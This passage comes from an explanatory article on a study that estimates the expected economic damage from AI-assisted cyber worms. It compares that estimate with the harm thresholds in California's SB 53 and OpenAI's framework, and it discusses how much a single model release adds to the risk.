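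The two projects are not fully independent. A related paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), lists both Halstead and Righetti among its advisers and reviewers, with the caveat that their help does not imply endorsement. Similar answers from the two approaches would therefore be somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between researchers who had never worked together.

Among insurers' studies, the Lloyd's scenarios estimate what a severe worm would cost, and CyberCube and Munich Re asked in a survey how far one could spread. Neither the scenarios nor the survey estimates how much AI changes the chance of an attack.

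### How much harm is too much?

Halstead and Righetti do not say how much risk would be acceptable, and they note that there is little agreement on this. Two existing thresholds differ by a factor of 100. SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, uses $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI's framework tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. (Righetti now leads threat modelling at OpenAI, but did this work at GovAI.) Anthropic's safety policy did not cover cyber risk when Halstead and Righetti wrote their study.

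These thresholds are based on the size of a possible harm, so they can't be compared directly with an expected loss of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. A 1% chance of a $100 billion worm and a 50% chance of a $2 billion worm have the same expected damage, $1 billion. Both worms would exceed California's threshold, but the second would be far below OpenAI's.

WannaCry probably caused more than $1 billion in damage and NotPetya almost certainly did, but a $100 billion worm would be close to the worst case. If damage follows a lognormal distribution (most attacks are fairly small and a few are very large) and 90% of attacks cost between $1 billion and $150 billion, about 8% would cost more than $100 billion. In the worked example, the yearly chance of such an attack would then rise from about one in 280 to one in 50 if AI did all the work for TA2. These odds depend heavily on the assumed distribution,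 but they suggest that even OpenAI's much higher threshold could be relevant to worms.

A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much its own release would add. If another company is going to publish an equally capable open-weight model six months later, the first release brings the danger forward by six months. At $1 billion to $10 billion in expected damage a year, that adds roughly $0.5 billion to $5 billion in total. Halstead and Righetti therefore suggest that companies setting thresholds consider the costs over about six to 12 months, since open-weight models tend to catch up within that time.

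This reasoning makes sense for a single company that cannot influence the others. But if every company reasons this way, each can assume most of the long-term damage would have happened anyway, and nobody takes responsibility for it. A government that can set rules for all of them should count all of the damage.
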